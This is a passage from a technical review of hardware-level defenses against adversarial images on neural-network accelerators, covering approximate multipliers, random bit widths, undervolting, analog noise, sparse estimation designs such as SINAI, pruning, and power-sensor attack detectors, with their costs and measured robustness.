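which is 0.85 if *m* is 30%. Guesmi and colleagues also describe the saving as a 50% cut in power, which is true at an unchanged clock frequency. If the chip used the shorter delay to run the multipliers as fast as possible, they would draw about 1.7 times the original power, though still with half the energy per multiplication. *Defending with Errors* (2022), a later version of the work, reports reductions of 50% to 88% in power and 67% to 81% in delay.

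Guesmi and colleagues used eight attacks to create adversarial images on the exact networks, then tested those images on the approximate ones. All the images fooled the exact networks. Depending on the attack, 1% to 28% of them fooled the approximate LeNet-5, and 12% to 38% fooled the approximate AlexNet. Attackers who trained a substitute network on the approximate LeNet-5's outputs did no better, succeeding 0% to 27% of the time.

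Other approximate multipliers don't reliably give this protection. *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?* (Siddique and Hoque, 2021) tested LeNet-5 with eight 8-bit multipliers from a public library, also using adversarial images created on an exact network. Under most attacks the approximate networks did no better than the exact one, and those with the least exact multipliers often did much worse. One PGD attack lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point on the exact network and by 23 points on one approximate network.

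In their best-known result, an attack that lowers the image's contrast caused a 53% loss of accuracy in an approximate network but only 0.06% in the exact one. The approximate network fell to 45%, which is 53 points below the exact network's 98%. But it scored only 93% on normal images, so the attack itself lowered its accuracy by 48 points. The other seven approximate networks lost at most 3 points each, so the effect depends heavily on the multiplier. The result shows that a badly chosen multiplier can make a network more vulnerable, but not that approximate multipliers generally do.

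The two studies probably differ for several reasons. AMA5 makes larger errors than the library designs. Guesmi and colleagues also included attacks such as DeepFool, whose images are only just misclassified, so a modest error can restore the correct class.

### Switching between bit widths

Rounding weights and intermediate values to fewer bits also introduces errors and saves energy, but a fixed amount of rounding protects less than AMA5 does. In a comparison by Guesmi and colleagues, 60% to 74% of the adversarial images created on an exact network also fooled a version with 4-bit weights. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) instead changes the number of bits at random from one input to the next.

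They found that adversarial images created at one bit width often fail at another, even when the weights come from the same trained network. Their hypothesis is that the difference in rounding masks the attacker's change. Here is an invented example with values between 0 and 1:

| | Exact value | Rounded to 4 bits | Rounded to 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.470 | 0.467 | 0.484 |
| After the attack | 0.510 | 0.533 | 0.516 |
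| Change | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.032 |

After rounding, the same amount added by the attacker has twice as large an effect with 4 bits as with 5. An attack tuned to one pattern of rounding across thousands of values therefore works less well against another.

Fu and colleagues strengthen the effect through adversarial training. At each training step, they choose a random bit width, create adversarial images for it and train the network on them at the same width. The network keeps separate normalization statistics for each width. During use, the chip picks a random width from 4 to 16 bits for each input. This choice takes fewer than four random bits, so the random number generator adds almost no overhead.

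The main overhead comes from a MAC unit that works at every width. Stripes, an earlier accelerator, processes numbers bit by bit over several cycles, so it supports any width but is slow. Bit Fusion, another earlier design, combines many 2-bit multipliers to finish an 8-bit multiplication in one cycle, but it supports only 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits. In both types of design, the circuits that shift and add partial results take up more than 60% of the MAC unit's area.

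Fu and colleagues combine four bit-by-bit units, each of which handles numbers of up to 4 bits. For longer numbers, the unit splits each value *a* into an upper half *a*<sup>H</sup> and a lower half *a*<sup>L</sup> of *m* bits, so that *a* = 2<sup>*m*</sup>*a*<sup>H</sup> + *a*<sup>L</sup>. A sum of *n* products then becomes

$$\sum_i a_i b_i = 2^{2m}\sum_i a_i^H b_i^H + 2^m\sum_i a_i^H b_i^L + 2^m\sum_i a_i^L b_i^H + \sum_i a_i^L b_i^L .$$

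In this form, the unit adds all the partial products of the same scale before shifting the totals. It needs four shifters instead of 4*n*, and the share of its area used for shifting and adding drops to 39.7%.

In simulations based on a 28-nanometre process, with equal areas for memory and MAC units, the design had these advantages over the two earlier ones on six networks at four widths:

| Compared with | Throughput | Energy efficiency |
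|---|---|---|
| Bit Fusion | 1.41x to 2.88x | 1.91x to 7.58x |
| Stripes | 1.15x to 4.59x | 1.25x to 2.85x |

Part of the gain comes from a program that searches for the best order for moving data through the chip. None of the gain comes from the defense, because an undefended network could run on the same MAC units. Measuring the defense's own overhead requires comparing random widths with a fixed width on the same chip.

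Fu and colleagues describe their schedule in enough detail for an estimate. Their unit completes a 4-bit multiplication every cycle on average, a 5-bit or 6-bit one every three cycles and a 7-bit or 8-bit one every four. It splits longer numbers into four shorter multiplications, which take about 12 cycles for 9 to 12 bits and 16 cycles for 13 to 16 bits. If every width is equally likely and memory never slows the chip down, the average times are:

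| Bit width | Cycles per multiplication | Relative to fixed 8-bit | Relative to fixed 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 1 | 0.25x | 1x |
| Always 8 | 4 | 1x | 4x |
| Random, 4 to 8 | 3 | 0.75x | 3x |
| Random, 4 to 16 | about 10 | about 2.4x | about 10x |

So random switching saves time compared with a fixed 8-bit network only if the designer leaves out the longer widths. Fu and colleagues present this choice as an advantage, because a device can switch to shorter widths when its battery is low or the surroundings seem safe, at some cost in robustness. But their main robustness results use the full range of 4 to 16 bits, which is the slowest row in the table. For the classifier PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255, the accuracies are:

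| Test | Adversarial training alone | With random widths |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.2% | 65.2% |
| Bandits, an attack without gradients | 59.8% | 71.8% |
| Ensemble attack, 20 steps | 51.2% | 60.1% |
| AutoAttack | 47.2% | 54.6% |

AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, cuts the benefit of random widths to 7 points, about half the benefit under PGD. In both tests the attacker guesses a width at random. Fu and colleagues also designed an ensemble attack that averages the network's output over all the widths. Accuracy under this attack is 5 points lower than under ordinary PGD. They don't report a version of AutoAttack that averages over the widths, which would probably lower the 54.6% accuracy.

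Ganesan and colleagues also tested random widths and found low accuracy on normal images. Adversarial training probably explains much of the low accuracy, because the network in the table scores about 82% with or without switching, while an ordinary network of this type usually exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10.

### Errors that an attacker can reproduce

Samavatian and colleagues object that the errors in both designs depend on the input, so an attacker could reproduce them. An AMA5 multiplier always gives the same wrong product for the same two numbers. Anyone who knows the circuit can simulate it and search directly for images that fool the approximate network. Guesmi and colleagues similarly criticize networks with fixed rounding as deterministic and easy to reverse-engineer, but their own multiplier is deterministic too.

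Guesmi and colleagues answer the objection with a white-box test in which the attacker knows the multiplier. The attacks still succeeded, but they had to change the images more. The average Euclidean length of the change rose by 1.23 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and by 5.12 for DeepFool. Simulating the multiplier was so slow that a single adversarial image took five to six days, so they could test only these two attacks on a small number of images and had little opportunity to tune either attack to the defense. *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (2024) has since extended tests of approximate multipliers to networks as large as ResNet-50.

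Choosing the bit width at random gives partial protection, because the attacker can't know which width the chip will use. But there are only 13 widths from 4 to 16 bits, far fewer than the random weight patterns of a noisy pass, so an attacker can average over every width, as the ensemble attack does.

Both defenses also have trouble with larger networks. Samavatian and colleagues built versions of them for VGG16 and ResNet50 and attacked them with high-confidence adversarial images. Once the attacker's confidence was high enough, the defended networks classified fewer than 20% of the images correctly. Comparing the defended network's answer with the undefended network's detected more attacks, but still fewer than half at the highest confidence levels. Feature squeezing did better than either defense, but it is much slower.

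Samavatian and colleagues were promoting a rival design, and they replaced the 32-bit AMA5 multiplier with 8-bit ones from the library that Siddique and Hoque also used. AMA5 might have done somewhat better, because its errors are larger. Still, the result fits their experiments on VGG16, where most attacks also went undetected at low fixed error rates.

Guesmi and colleagues suggest changing the approximation over time, and *Increasing Robustness against Adversarial Attacks through Ensemble of Approximate Multipliers* (2022) proposes using several multipliers together. Such variation would make the errors harder to reproduce but not larger, so high-confidence attacks would remain a problem.

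### Lowering the supply voltage

Errors caused by a low supply voltage are harder to reproduce because they vary from one run to the next. The time a logic gate takes to switch is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{V}{(V-V_t)^{\alpha}},$$

where *V* is the supply voltage, *V<sub>t</sub>* the threshold at which transistors turn on and α a constant for the manufacturing process. With a threshold of 0.4 volts and α = 1.3, lowering the supply from 1.0 to 0.8 volts makes gates about 35% slower. It also cuts dynamic energy by about 36%, because this energy is roughly proportional to *V*². If the clock frequency stays the same, some signals arrive too late and the circuit stores a wrong bit.

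Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (*Stochastic-HMDs*, 2021) used these errors to protect a malware detector, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The detector judges a program by how often it executes different types of instruction. Attackers can evade it by inserting harmless instructions into their malware, such as one that adds zero to a register. One extra instruction in each block of code cut the undefended detector's accuracy on malware from about 92% to 24%.

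Islam and colleagues expect the errors to look random because the effect of a late signal depends on the input, the circuit's previous calculation and the temperature. Their design needs a separate supply voltage for the detector but no additional logic. On an FPGA, an alternative defense that switches randomly between two detectors used about three times as many lookup tables and 1.9 times as many memory blocks.

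The voltage on the FPGA board couldn't be lowered, so the power figures for the hardware version come from a simulated multiplier in a 90-nanometre process. When 40% of operations were faulty, the multiplier used 47% less power and the malware detector lost about 10% of its accuracy. At a fault rate of 10%, the detector lost only about 2% and was already harder to copy. A network trained on the detector's answers agreed with it on 75.5% of programs, compared with 99.1% when the detector was undefended. However, malware designed to fool the copy also got past the real detector more often as the fault rate increased, because the faults made the real detector less accurate. All the attacks were black-box.

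The robustness results also come from simulated faults, and real chips may not tolerate such high rates. Islam and colleagues lowered the voltage of an Intel laptop processor and counted the errors. At 107 millivolts below normal, one multiplication in a billion was faulty, and at 115 millivolts below, one in 100,000 was. Lowering the voltage much further crashed the system. The simulated 10% fault rate is 10,000 times the highest rate they measured. A detector with its own power supply could perhaps go lower without crashing the rest of the chip, but nobody has shown this for their design.

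*Faults That Fortify* (2026) instead lowers the voltage of a graphics processor during training. This causes small errors in every calculation, which act like the random noise that developers sometimes add to make a network more robust. The errors mostly change the least significant digits, so the network still reaches full accuracy on normal images. This approach needs no extra computation or circuits. But if the finished network runs at normal voltage, it no longer has these random errors, and any protection has to come from the weights it learned.

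### Noise that analog chips already have

Some experimental chips are inherently noisy. In analog in-memory computing, each weight is stored as the conductance of a memory device. The inputs arrive as electrical signals, and the currents through the devices add up along a shared wire, so the memory performs the multiply-accumulate operations. The conductances never exactly match the intended weights, and they fluctuate slightly over time.

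Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, tested an image classifier on a real analog in-memory computing chip at IBM, using PGD and two attacks that don't rely on gradients. The chip was more robust than a digital accelerator with 4-bit weights running the same trained network. The protection needs no added hardware, but the chip's noise reduces accuracy on normal images by 4.1 points, to 84.3%.

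In simulations of the chip, Lammie and colleagues adjusted the strength of each noise source so that they all reduced normal accuracy by the same amount. Noise in a layer's output protected better than noise in its weights. It made no difference whether the noise changed on every calculation or stayed fixed after the chip was programmed. This suggests that fixed noise can protect a network, at least while the attacker doesn't know its exact values. An attack tuned to one analog chip is less useful against others because each chip makes its own errors, whereas every copy of an AMA5 multiplier makes the same ones.

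An attacker with full access to a particular chip can still estimate its actual weights by recording each layer's inputs and outputs. When Lammie and colleagues did this, the resulting attacks worked better on the chip than attacks designed on a simulated version, but less well than comparable attacks on the digital accelerator.

Developers of analog chips often simulate device flaws during training so that the network learns to tolerate them. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) found that this training significantly improves robustness to attacks, even when developers have limited knowledge of the flaws to expect. Lu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlikely Hero*, propose using the flaws of chips that calculate with light as a built-in defense.

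Lammie and colleagues expect the natural protection of analog chips to weaken as manufacturers make the devices more precise. Designers could then add suitable noise on purpose, but this would again reduce accuracy slightly.

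## How far can sparsification pay for a defense?

Approximate multipliers and shorter numbers reduce the energy each operation uses, while sparsification saves energy by skipping operations. *DNNShield* skips operations only in its second pass, so it is always slower than the undefended chip. A single-pass defense that skips operations could be faster than the undefended chip, as long as choosing what to skip takes less time than skipping saves.

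Suppose that a chip first makes a cheap estimate of every value in a layer's output. It keeps the estimate for a share ρ of the values and computes the others exactly. If the estimates and the added control take a share *e* of the baseline's time, the total relative to the baseline is

$$T=e+(1-\rho).$$

The chip beats the baseline whenever ρ is larger than *e*, and the errors in the estimates serve as noise against an attacker.

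In *Enhance DNN Adversarial Robustness and Efficiency via Injecting Noise to Non-Essential Neurons*, Liu, Gagnon and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in software. They counted bit operations, a measure that gives less weight to multiplications of shorter numbers. Keeping the estimate for 90% of the values cut the count by 82.6%, and keeping it for 99% cut it by 91.6%. Both results imply an *e* of about 0.074, so by this measure skipping reduces the total once it covers more than about 7% of the values.

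### Using estimates as noise

Liu, Hou and colleagues turned the method into a chip design in *SINAI*, a 2025 manuscript that was still under review. An ordinary layer multiplies its input *X* by a matrix of 16-bit weights *W* and adds a constant *b* to get its output, *Z* = *WX* + *b*. *SINAI* first shortens the input by multiplying it by *P*, a fixed random matrix whose entries are −1, 0 or 1 times a common scaling factor. This step needs only additions and subtractions, and about two thirds of the entries are 0. The chip then multiplies the shortened input by a small matrix of 4-bit weights to get an estimate of every output:

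$$\tilde Z=\tilde W P X+\tilde b .$$

A threshold picks out the largest estimates. The chip computes those outputs exactly and keeps the estimates for the rest. If the mask *M* is 1 for the chosen outputs and 0 for the others, the next layer receives

$$Z'=M\odot Z+(1-M)\odot\tilde Z ,$$

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Here is an invented example in which the chip computes one output in eight exactly:

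| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.3 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| Exact value | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Passed on | 0.3 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | −1.1 | 0.5 |

The chip doesn't calculate the other seven values exactly. The resulting errors, such as −0.3 for output 4, serve as the noise, so the design needs no random number generator.

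Liu, Hou and colleagues protect the largest values because the network depends on them most. When they added noise to the largest 20% of values in ResNet-18, accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images fell by about 3 points. When they added noise to the smallest values first, accuracy held up until about 90% of the values were noisy.

The developer first puts the network through ordinary adversarial training, then trains the small matrix to imitate the exact outputs, and finally fine-tunes the result briefly on adversarial images. In the 2024 version, the adversarial training took 200 passes through the training data, the imitation 50 and the fine-tuning one.

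### Fixed patterns such as 7:8

In the basic design the exact outputs can fall anywhere, so each column of the output needs a different set of weights, and the chip keeps fetching weights it has used before. It also has to write the exact and estimated results to scattered addresses. A "writeback manager" with two queues handles these writes and adds at most eight clock cycles under typical conditions.

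An enhanced version, SINAI-e, imposes a pattern such as 7:8, in which it keeps the estimate for seven values in every group of eight and computes one exactly. (In Nvidia's 2:4 pattern for sparse weights, the first number instead counts the values that stay.) The pattern lets the chip load the weights for a group of eight outputs once, reuse them for every column, and determine in advance where each result goes. Liu, Hou and colleagues used the saved memory bandwidth to double the width of the vector unit, which does the multiplications.

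The pattern sometimes protects the wrong values. Suppose the group in the table sits next to a group whose largest estimate is 0.4. Without the pattern, the best two of the sixteen outputs to protect would be 1.8 and 1.3, both in the first group. The 7:8 pattern allows only one output from each group, so the mechanism has to pick 1.8 and 0.4.

A fixed pattern such as 7:8 makes the running time predictable because the number of exact calculations is the same for every image. *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (2020) shows that the time and energy used by accelerators that skip zeros depend strongly on the number of zeros, so attackers can slow a chip down or drain its battery. If a design used only a fixed threshold, an attacker could look for images in which many estimates exceed it.

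### Area, power and speed

Liu, Hou and colleagues synthesized the circuits for a 45-nanometre process, used a standard model for the memory and estimated running times with their own simulator. All the figures are for one core. NPU-Base is a plain core that computes everything in 16 bits. NPU-Specialized adds separate low-precision circuits and can skip outputs.

| Core | Area | Relative to NPU-Base | Power | Relative to NPU-Base |
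|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPU-Base | 0.6457 mm² | | 162.6 mW | |
| NPU-Specialized | 0.7448 mm² | +15.3% | 163.1 mW | +0.3% |
| SINAI | 0.6833 mm² | +5.8% | 169.3 mW | +4.1% |
| SINAI-e | 0.8250 mm² | +27.8% | 249.1 mW | +53.2% |

SINAI is smaller than NPU-Specialized because it builds its 16-bit, 4-bit and ternary arithmetic from the same small adders. The paper also describes it as more power-efficient than NPU-Specialized, but in the table it draws 3.8% more power.

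The next table gives the speed-up over NPU-Base, then the improvement in energy efficiency. The percentages and patterns show the share of values that are estimated.

| Network | SINAI, 50% | SINAI, 87.5% | SINAI-e, 4:8 | SINAI-e, 7:8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.8x / 1.85x | 4.5x / 4.55x | 2.6x / 1.79x | 7.4x / 5.56x |
| WideResNet34-10 | 1.8x / 1.85x | 5.5x / 5.56x | 2.6x / 1.82x | 7.8x / 5.56x |
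| ResNet-50 | 1.6x / 1.67x | 3.9x / 3.85x | 1.8x / 1.64x | 4.3x / 3.85x |
| ViT-S, feed-forward layers only | 1.9x / 1.92x | 6.4x / 6.25x | 2.5x / 1.67x | 7.8x / 5.56x |

The formula for *T* fits the basic design well. On WideResNet34-10, a speed-up of 5.5 means a time of 0.18. The exact outputs account for 0.125 of that, which leaves about 0.05 for *e*, and the result at 50% gives the same value. For ResNet-50, *e* is about 0.13 because many of its filters cover a single position in the image. Exact calculation already takes little compute for such small filters, so the estimate saves less.

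SINAI-e gets its speed from both skipping and a wider vector unit. The 4:8 pattern computes half the outputs exactly, so skipping alone could at most double the speed, but SINAI-e reaches 2.6x. The wider unit also takes up area and power, so SINAI-e uses about as much energy per image as the basic design, and sometimes more. It is therefore better suited to devices that need quick results than to those with small batteries.

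For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, Liu, Hou and colleagues timed only the feed-forward layers, which process each patch of the image separately. The 7.8x speedup therefore excludes the attention layers, which compare the patches with each other. If the feed-forward layers took two thirds of the original running time and the rest stayed the same, the whole network would run about 2.4 times as fast.

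Accuracy also limits how much the chip can skip. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, ResNet-18 and WideResNet34-10 could use 7:8 sparsity without losing accuracy on normal images. On ImageNet, whose images are larger and more varied, ResNet-50 could use only 50% or 4:8 sparsity. Its usable speed-up on ImageNet is therefore 1.6x or 1.8x, not the 3.9x or 4.3x in the table.

### What an undefended chip would gain

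These speed-ups compare a sparse, partly 4-bit defended chip with a dense 16-bit undefended one. NPU-Specialized would be a fairer baseline, but *SINAI* reports only its area and power, not its speed.

The skipping does not depend on the defense, though. Liu Liu, the last author of *SINAI*, had already helped to develop the same technique purely to save time. In *DUET*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2020) presented an accelerator that shortens each input with a random matrix of −1, 0 and 1, estimates the outputs with 4-bit weights and recomputes the important ones in 16 bits. Many networks set every negative output to zero, so a clearly negative estimate does not need to be recomputed. Across image classifiers and networks for sequences such as text, the accelerator was on average 2.24 times as fast as normal execution and 1.97 times as energy-efficient. The estimation circuit took up 6.6% of the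 area. A related software version, in *Boosting Deep Neural Network Efficiency with Dual-Module Inference* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2020), cut the operations of image classifiers by a factor of 3.02 and lost 0.5% accuracy.

To isolate the price of the defense, let both chips skip as much as they can without losing accuracy on normal images. If the undefended network can skip a share ρ<sub>u</sub> and the defended one ρ<sub>d</sub>, the relative running time is

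$$\frac{T_{\text{defended}}}{T_{\text{undefended}}}=\frac{e+1-\rho_d}{e+1-\rho_u}.$$

*SINAI* reports that estimating up to 90% of the values does no harm on CIFAR, so an owner who didn't care about attacks could run the same chip in the same way. If the chip estimates the same share of values with and without the defense, the ratio is 1. The noise then makes the chip neither slower nor faster, and the 7.8x measures the benefit of the sparse core.

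The 16-bit baseline inflates the gain further. According to Liu, Hou and colleagues, their vector unit breaks a 16-bit multiplication into 4-bit pieces. That takes 16 small products, while an 8-bit multiplication takes four. A dense 8-bit network could therefore run up to four times as fast on similar hardware, if memory kept up. If the exact part of *SINAI* also switched to 8 bits and the estimates took as long as before, the time relative to the dense 8-bit network would be

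$$T_8=4e+(1-\rho).$$

For WideResNet34-10 at 87.5%, this reduces the speed-up from 5.5x to about 2.9x. For ResNet-50 at 50%, the share it tolerates on ImageNet, *T*<sub>8</sub> is about 1, so the estimates cancel the savings from skipping. The calculation is rough because some of *e* might shrink along with the exact part. But many accelerators already use 8 bits, and on those the design could be no faster than a dense network.

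### Accuracy under attack

If the noise adds no overhead, even modest protection could justify using it. These are the accuracies, in percent, of three adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel.

| Test | CIFAR-10: no noise | 90% | 7:8 | CIFAR-100: no noise | 90% | 7:8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 81.7 | 82.4 | 82.2 | 54.9 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
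| PGD, 20 steps | 52.5 | 67.3 | 65.7 | 28.9 | 42.5 | 39.6 |
| AutoAttack | 48.5 | 63.8 | 57.3 | 24.6 | 35.3 | 30.1 |
| Square, an attack without gradients | – | – | – | 29.2 | 44.1 | 31.6 |
| Adaptive PGD, estimates | 52.5 | 56.2 | 53.9 | 28.9 | 31.7 | 29.1 |
| Adaptive PGD, mask | 52.5 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 28.9 | 35.0 | 32.1 |

In the last two rows, the attackers know the defense. The first knows how the chip makes its estimates and changes the image to make the estimated and exact values differ as much as possible. The second knows which outputs the chip computes exactly and ignores the gradients of all the others.

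The attack on the estimates removes most of the benefit, although Liu, Hou and colleagues conclude that *SINAI* stays strongly robust under both attacks. On CIFAR-10, the gain from 90% noise falls from 14.7 points to 3.7. The gain from the 7:8 pattern, which gives the highest speed-ups, falls from 13.2 points to 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and is only 0.1 points on CIFAR-100, so this pattern protects hardly better than adversarial training alone.

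On CIFAR-10 with 90% noise, PGD with one added term lowers accuracy to 56.2%, while AutoAttack lowers it to only 63.8%. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, and it does more damage than PGD to the network without noise. An adaptive version of AutoAttack might remove the remaining gain.

The Square attack gives similar evidence. It tries random changes and sees only the network's outputs, so it should be weaker than PGD, which follows the gradients. Against 7:8 on CIFAR-100, however, Square lowers accuracy to 31.6%, compared with 39.6% for PGD. The gap is wider on WideResNet34-10, at 35.0% for Square and 47.4% for PGD. This is a typical sign that a defense makes the gradients misleading without removing the adversarial images. Against 90% noise, Square has no such advantage on ResNet-18 and only a small one on WideResNet34-10, so that setting may protect better.

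The 2024 version reports a similarly suspicious result. With 99% of the values estimated, ResNet-18 correctly classified 79.5% of normal CIFAR-10 images and 74.6% of those attacked with PGD. Such a crude calculation seems unlikely to make a network almost immune to the attack. Liu, Gagnon and colleagues suggest that misleading gradients explain why noise in the largest values raises accuracy under PGD, but they don't apply this explanation to noise in the smaller ones.

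Liu, Hou and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could average the noise away. Averaging over ten runs left accuracy under PGD at 67.8%, compared with 67.3% for a single run, and they take this as evidence that the noise is hard to average out. But *P* and the small weight matrix are fixed after training, so the same image should produce the same errors every time, and averaging identical runs has no effect. An attacker with a copy of the chip's parameters can reproduce these errors, just as they can reproduce those of an approximate multiplier.

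For larger networks, *SINAI* reports results only for ordinary attacks. On ImageNet, with changes of at most 4/255, the 4:8 pattern raised ResNet-50's accuracy under 50 steps of PGD from 39.8% to 47.2% and lowered accuracy on normal images from 65.4% to 64.8%. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, 7:8 noise in the feed-forward layers raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 23.2% to 27.6% and lowered accuracy on normal images by 1 point. Noise in the attention layers raised accuracy on normal images by about 4 points but raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 2.4.

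### Sparse detectors

Skipping can also reduce the overhead of a separate detector. *A Hybrid Sparse-dense Defensive DNN Accelerator Architecture against Adversarial Example Attacks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends *DNNGuard* for this purpose. In the resulting accelerator, sDNNGuard, the classifier and the detector can each be dense or sparse, and the chip's processor core also converts weights and intermediate values into the compressed formats that sparse calculation needs.

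Wang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 1.42x over state-of-the-art accelerators. The earlier design had the same average speed-up over a pair of separate dense accelerators, so this figure alone doesn't show how much sparsity contributes or how much overhead the defense adds to an undefended classifier.

The benefit depends on which network is sparse. Suppose that pruning leaves a share *w* of the classifier's *W* operations and a share *d* of the detector's *D*. If the hardware skips everything that pruning removed, the defended chip performs *wW* + *dD* operations. Take a detector as large as the classifier:

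| | Operations | Compared with a dense classifier | Compared with the same classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dense | 2*W* | 2x | 2x |
| Both pruned to half | *W* | 1x | 2x |
| Only the detector pruned, to a fifth | 1.2*W* | 1.2x | 1.2x |

The defense in the second row doubles the pruned classifier's runtime, although it appears to add no overhead. Pruning only the detector does reduce the overhead, and it leaves the classifier unchanged.

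### Does pruning itself make a network more robust?

A designer could leave out both the estimates and the detector if pruning a network's weights made it harder to attack. Pruning happens before the chip goes into use, so it would add no work during inference, and an accelerator that can skip zeros would run the pruned network faster.

The evidence depends on how the developer prunes. The simplest method removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. As *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) explains, this method can't take robustness into account, because a weight's size doesn't indicate how an attacker could use it. HYDRA, an earlier method that the paper builds on, learns an importance score for every weight on adversarial images. It keeps the highest-scoring weights and continues to train them adversarially. HYDRA removes a larger share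 of weights from some layers than from others, whereas the simple method usually removes the same share from every layer.

According to Liu, Gagnon and colleagues, earlier work shows that sparsity brings modest gains that are hard to control. Moderate sparsity helps maintain robustness, but too much makes a network more vulnerable. They suspect that heavy pruning starts to remove neurons the network needs for normal images too.

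Other results suggest that networks can be pruned much more heavily before they become less robust. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a study of networks that learn by trial and error, cites experiments on ordinary classifiers in which networks that had lost up to about 96% of their weights still did better under attack than the originals. Those networks were "lottery tickets", small parts of a large network that can learn the task on their own. The two findings can both be true, since a large network on an easy task has many more weights to spare than a small network on a hard one. A designer therefore can't judge how much pruning is safe from a percentage alone.

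*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports one of the clearer recent gains. It removes weights that respond mainly to an image's style, such as photograph or sketch, so that the network copes better with unfamiliar styles. With 80% of its weights removed this way, a network also beat the dense version on two datasets at nearly every strength of two gradient attacks, the Fast Gradient Sign Method and PGD. The paper hypothesizes that these attacks may exploit the removed weights, but goes no further because sensitivity to style is not the same as sensitivity to small pixel changes. Neither attack tests whether pruning only made the network's gradients less useful to an attacker, as the Square attack does for *SINAI*.

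Such a network would also speed up a chip by less than the ideal factor of five from skipping 80% of the multiplications, because the removed weights are scattered irregularly. Mahmoud and colleagues' look-ahead circuit, for example, can give at most a threefold speed-up because its buffer is small. A regular pattern would suit the hardware better, but the developer would have to keep some weights that the pruning method had marked for removal.

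## What does it cost to detect attacks from a chip's power draw and activity counters?

A monitor can look for attacks in the side effects of a calculation, such as small dips in the supply voltage or the number of zeros in each layer's output. This requires no second network, second run or changes to the accelerator's MAC units. It does require hardware, either on the chip or next to it, to measure the signal and decide whether it is abnormal.

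### Why an altered input changes the power draw

A digital circuit uses dynamic power mainly when its bits change. Changing an 8-bit register from 00001111 to 00001110 flips one bit, while changing it from 00001111 to 11110000 flips all eight and takes far more energy. An adversarial image produces unusual intermediate values, which cause an unusual pattern of flips, especially in the last layers, where the values must change enough to alter the answer.

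In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) tested this link on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They used three attacks to make the network read images of a 0 as a 6, then recorded the last layer's outputs and the power draw during that layer. Normal images scored low on both measures of abnormality, and adversarial images scored high. Later layers gave a clearer signal than earlier ones.

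The signal is weak, though. On ResNet-20, a classifier of small photographs, the power traces of one normal and one adversarial image looked almost identical. The difference became visible when Paul and Zuzak averaged 150 traces of each kind. A detector in use can't rely on averaging, because an attacker may submit an image only once, so the detector has to filter out the noise instead.

### A voltage sensor made of ordinary logic

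An FPGA can measure its own supply voltage through the speed of its circuits, because logic slows down when the voltage drops. A time-to-digital converter (TDC) sends a clock signal down a chain of small delay elements, with a register at each one. When the registers sample the signal, those it has passed hold a 1 and the others hold a 0, so the number of 1s shows how far the signal got.

For example, the signal might pass 32 of 64 registers at normal voltage. If heavy activity in the MAC array lowers the voltage, the signal might pass only 29. Repeating the measurement every clock cycle gives a power trace.

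*Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) explains that the designer of a time-to-digital converter (TDC) must adjust an initial delay so that the signal stops near the middle of the chain. Otherwise the registers might all hold the same value, and the sensor would miss small changes. A TDC usually uses the FPGA's fast adder connections, and the designer has to fix their position on the chip. The newer routing delay sensor uses the FPGA's general wiring and lets the design software place the registers freely.

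UniGuard, a 2023 monitor for FPGA accelerators, feeds the trace from a TDC to a classifier trained to recognize several types of attack. Its reported detection accuracy is 94.0%, and it worked with different sensor positions and sampling frequencies. These matter because a TDC measures the voltage only at its own location and can miss short dips if it samples too slowly. Accuracy alone doesn't measure how many of the errors are false alarms.

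The sensor can also be outside the chip. *EMShepherd* (Ding, 2023) detects adversarial images from the electromagnetic signals that an FPGA accelerator emits. It detected 100% of them for most types of attack on two sets of small images. This takes no FPGA resources, but it requires a probe and a separate computer. Paul and Zuzak list its detection delay as 169 milliseconds, or about five frames of video.

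### What the sensors add to an FPGA

Meyers gives separate figures for the accelerator, the sensors and the detection logic on a large Xilinx FPGA. The last column compares the total for the sensors and detection logic with the figure for the accelerator alone.

| | Accelerator | Sensors | Detection logic | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | 97,508 | 2,136 | 60 | 2.3% |
| Flip-flops | 123,001 | 1,404 | 37 | 1.2% |
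| Power | 0.929 W | 0.275 W | 0.014 W | 31% |

The thesis gives the power overhead as less than 24% of total power, including the monitor. Relative to the undefended accelerator, the overhead is 31%. The sensors use so much power for their size partly because they run at 200 MHz, four times the accelerator's clock frequency. The monitor adds no running time, so the energy per image also rises by up to 31%. The design allows the sensors to switch off before the image is finished, which makes the increase smaller.

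The detection logic is tiny because it contains no neural network. It averages the sensor readings in each cycle, reduces the trace to a single number, such as its sum or minimum, and compares that number with a threshold. For harder tasks it divides the trace into sections with separate thresholds.

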